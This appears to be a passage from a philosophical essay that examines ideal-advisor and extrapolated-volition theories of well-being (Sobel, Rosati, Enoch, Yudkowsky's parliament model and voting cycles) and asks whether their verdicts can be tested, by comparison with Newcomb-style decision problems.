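crazy88 and the co-author suggest replacing the single perfect advisor with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. You would simulate many versions of a person, developed from different starting points and along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade. No version would have to live every life or forget anything.

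A parliament still needs rules. Suppose three versions of you rank three careers:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Doctor | Painter | Farmer |
| Version 2 | Painter | Farmer | Doctor |
| Version 3 | Farmer | Doctor | Painter |

The three versions of you prefer doctor to painter, painter to farmer, and farmer to doctor, each by two votes to one, so no option wins overall. Trading might break the deadlock, but the result would depend on what else they had to trade. Somebody also has to choose which versions vote. If most possible versions of you were insane, a random selection could produce what the post calls "a vote by the mad".

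In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky accepts the parliament as the best model so far and answers Sobel's worry about death separately. He suspects the worry arises because people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. Suppose the advisor's life is worth 100 and yours is worth 60. If the advisor sees your life as a loss of 40 and counts it double, your life scores −80, which looks worse than death if death scores 0. But if the advisor judges outcomes directly, 60 is better than 0. Yudkowsky adds that judging by gains and losses leads people into circular preferences, so extrapolation would have to correct it anyway.

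Yudkowsky has more trouble with the order of learning. He points out that experience doesn't always make someone a better judge, since a heroin addict may think heroin is an excellent idea. He would therefore judge possible lives by his present values instead of adopting whatever desires he would have while living them. This seems sensible for heroin, but it gives the present self more control over which changes count as improvements. Yudkowsky admits that this moves Sobel's problem more than it solves it.

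### Why the ideal self has authority over you

Even if everyone agreed on a single ideal self, you could ask why you should care what it wants. Rosati argues that your good must connect with what you care about, and that an informed self might care about other things. If you constantly point out your friends' faults, your ideal self would need empathy to understand how this hurts them. But if you have no empathy yourself, your ideal self's wishes may mean no more to you than an imaginary chocolate-lover's wishes mean to someone who hates chocolate.

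In the thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that people's motivations include ideals about what kind of person to be. If you want to be kinder, advice from a kinder self does connect with something you care about. This reply works only for people who have that ideal. Tubert makes the connection stronger by having the advisor take as given any desires that don't rest on other desires, such as a craving for pickles. But if Fred's hatred of Steve is such a desire, the advisor would have to take that as given too.

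David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to improve those desires first. It makes sense to put a new battery in your watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, whatever the watch showed would be right. Enoch suspects that philosophers idealise desires to get the answers they already think are correct. People make essentially the same charge of rationalisation against decision theories built to recommend one-boxing.

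Sobel thinks informed-desire theories are the most plausible accounts of well-being, despite his own objections to them. He replies that there is an independent reason to correct desires. If you want something only because you have a false idea of it, in a sense you don't want *it*. Similarly, ice-cream tasters clean their palates and vary the order of the flavours so that each person judges the actual taste, and the people who design the test needn't know which flavour will win. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig the answer would be unlikely to choose an ideal self whose desires are so difficult to discover.

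I find this a good reply to the charge of rigging when the correction concerns facts, but it works less well for the rest of Yudkowsky's proposal. Whoever decides which changes would make Fred "more the person he wished he were" has many more opportunities to let their own values influence the result.

Zhuang's recent objection to Railton's account uses the example of David, who is miserable and doesn't know that there is a music festival nearby. On Railton's account, whether going would be good for David depends on whether an informed David would want him to go. Zhuang thinks the account may be circular if we can't tell this without already knowing what is good for David. If we infer it from David's present love of music, his good depends on his present state of mind, a dependence Railton wanted to avoid. And if only the informed David would love music, it is unclear why that gives the actual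 David a reason to go.

The charge of circularity looks weak, because a definition can be correct even if nobody knows how to apply it. The last difficulty is close to the one Rosati raises. Sobel would answer that parents who say "try it, you might like it" are not appealing to anything alien to the child. This answer works if David would enjoy the festival once he got there, but not if he would first have to become a different person.

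### What anyone can check

Extrapolated volition passes the test of definition in simple cases, where people with very different values can agree that Fred's volition is to take B, or that someone reaching for a glass of bleach really wants water. Once extrapolation changes a person's character, they would have to guess what that person's volition is. Yudkowsky called his main definition "poetic" and his measures of predictability, contradiction and distance "ad hoc". In his later comment, he compared the task to programming a computer to play chess. Telling the computer to make "good moves" is useless, but the rules define checkmate, so a program can search for moves that lead to it. He hoped to make volition similarly precise.

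We can also check simple extrapolations independently. You can show Fred the contents of both boxes and ask him again. Researchers could predict what people will choose after learning more about two careers, then teach them and see whether the prediction was right. They could also teach half the group about medicine first and the other half about farming first. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other then chose medicine, that would be good evidence that some people's informed preferences depend on the order in which they learn. Nobody can run such tests on an extrapolation that takes a million years of moral growth. Where the possible paths lead to different results, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the options open, which is prudent but means there is no verdict to check.

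Even a perfect forecast of someone's future desires wouldn't show that those desires are better. In Newcomb's problem, as Schwarz describes it, every player wants only as much money as possible, so anybody can measure success by counting the winnings. With extrapolation, the measure of success is itself in dispute. Suppose your present self values a quiet life at 10 and a famous one at 4, while your extrapolated self values them at 3 and 9. The quiet life is best by your present self's scores and the famous one by your extrapolated self's, and you can't say which is right without deciding which self to trust.

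The motivation for updateless choice is therefore easier to test than the motivation for extrapolated volition. Counterfactual mugging has stated payoffs, so people who disagree about whether to pay can still agree on how much each policy earns on average, and could write programs to check. They would still disagree about whether that average is the right measure for someone who has already seen the coin land tails. In harder cases, they would also need to settle which predictions depend on the agent's choice.
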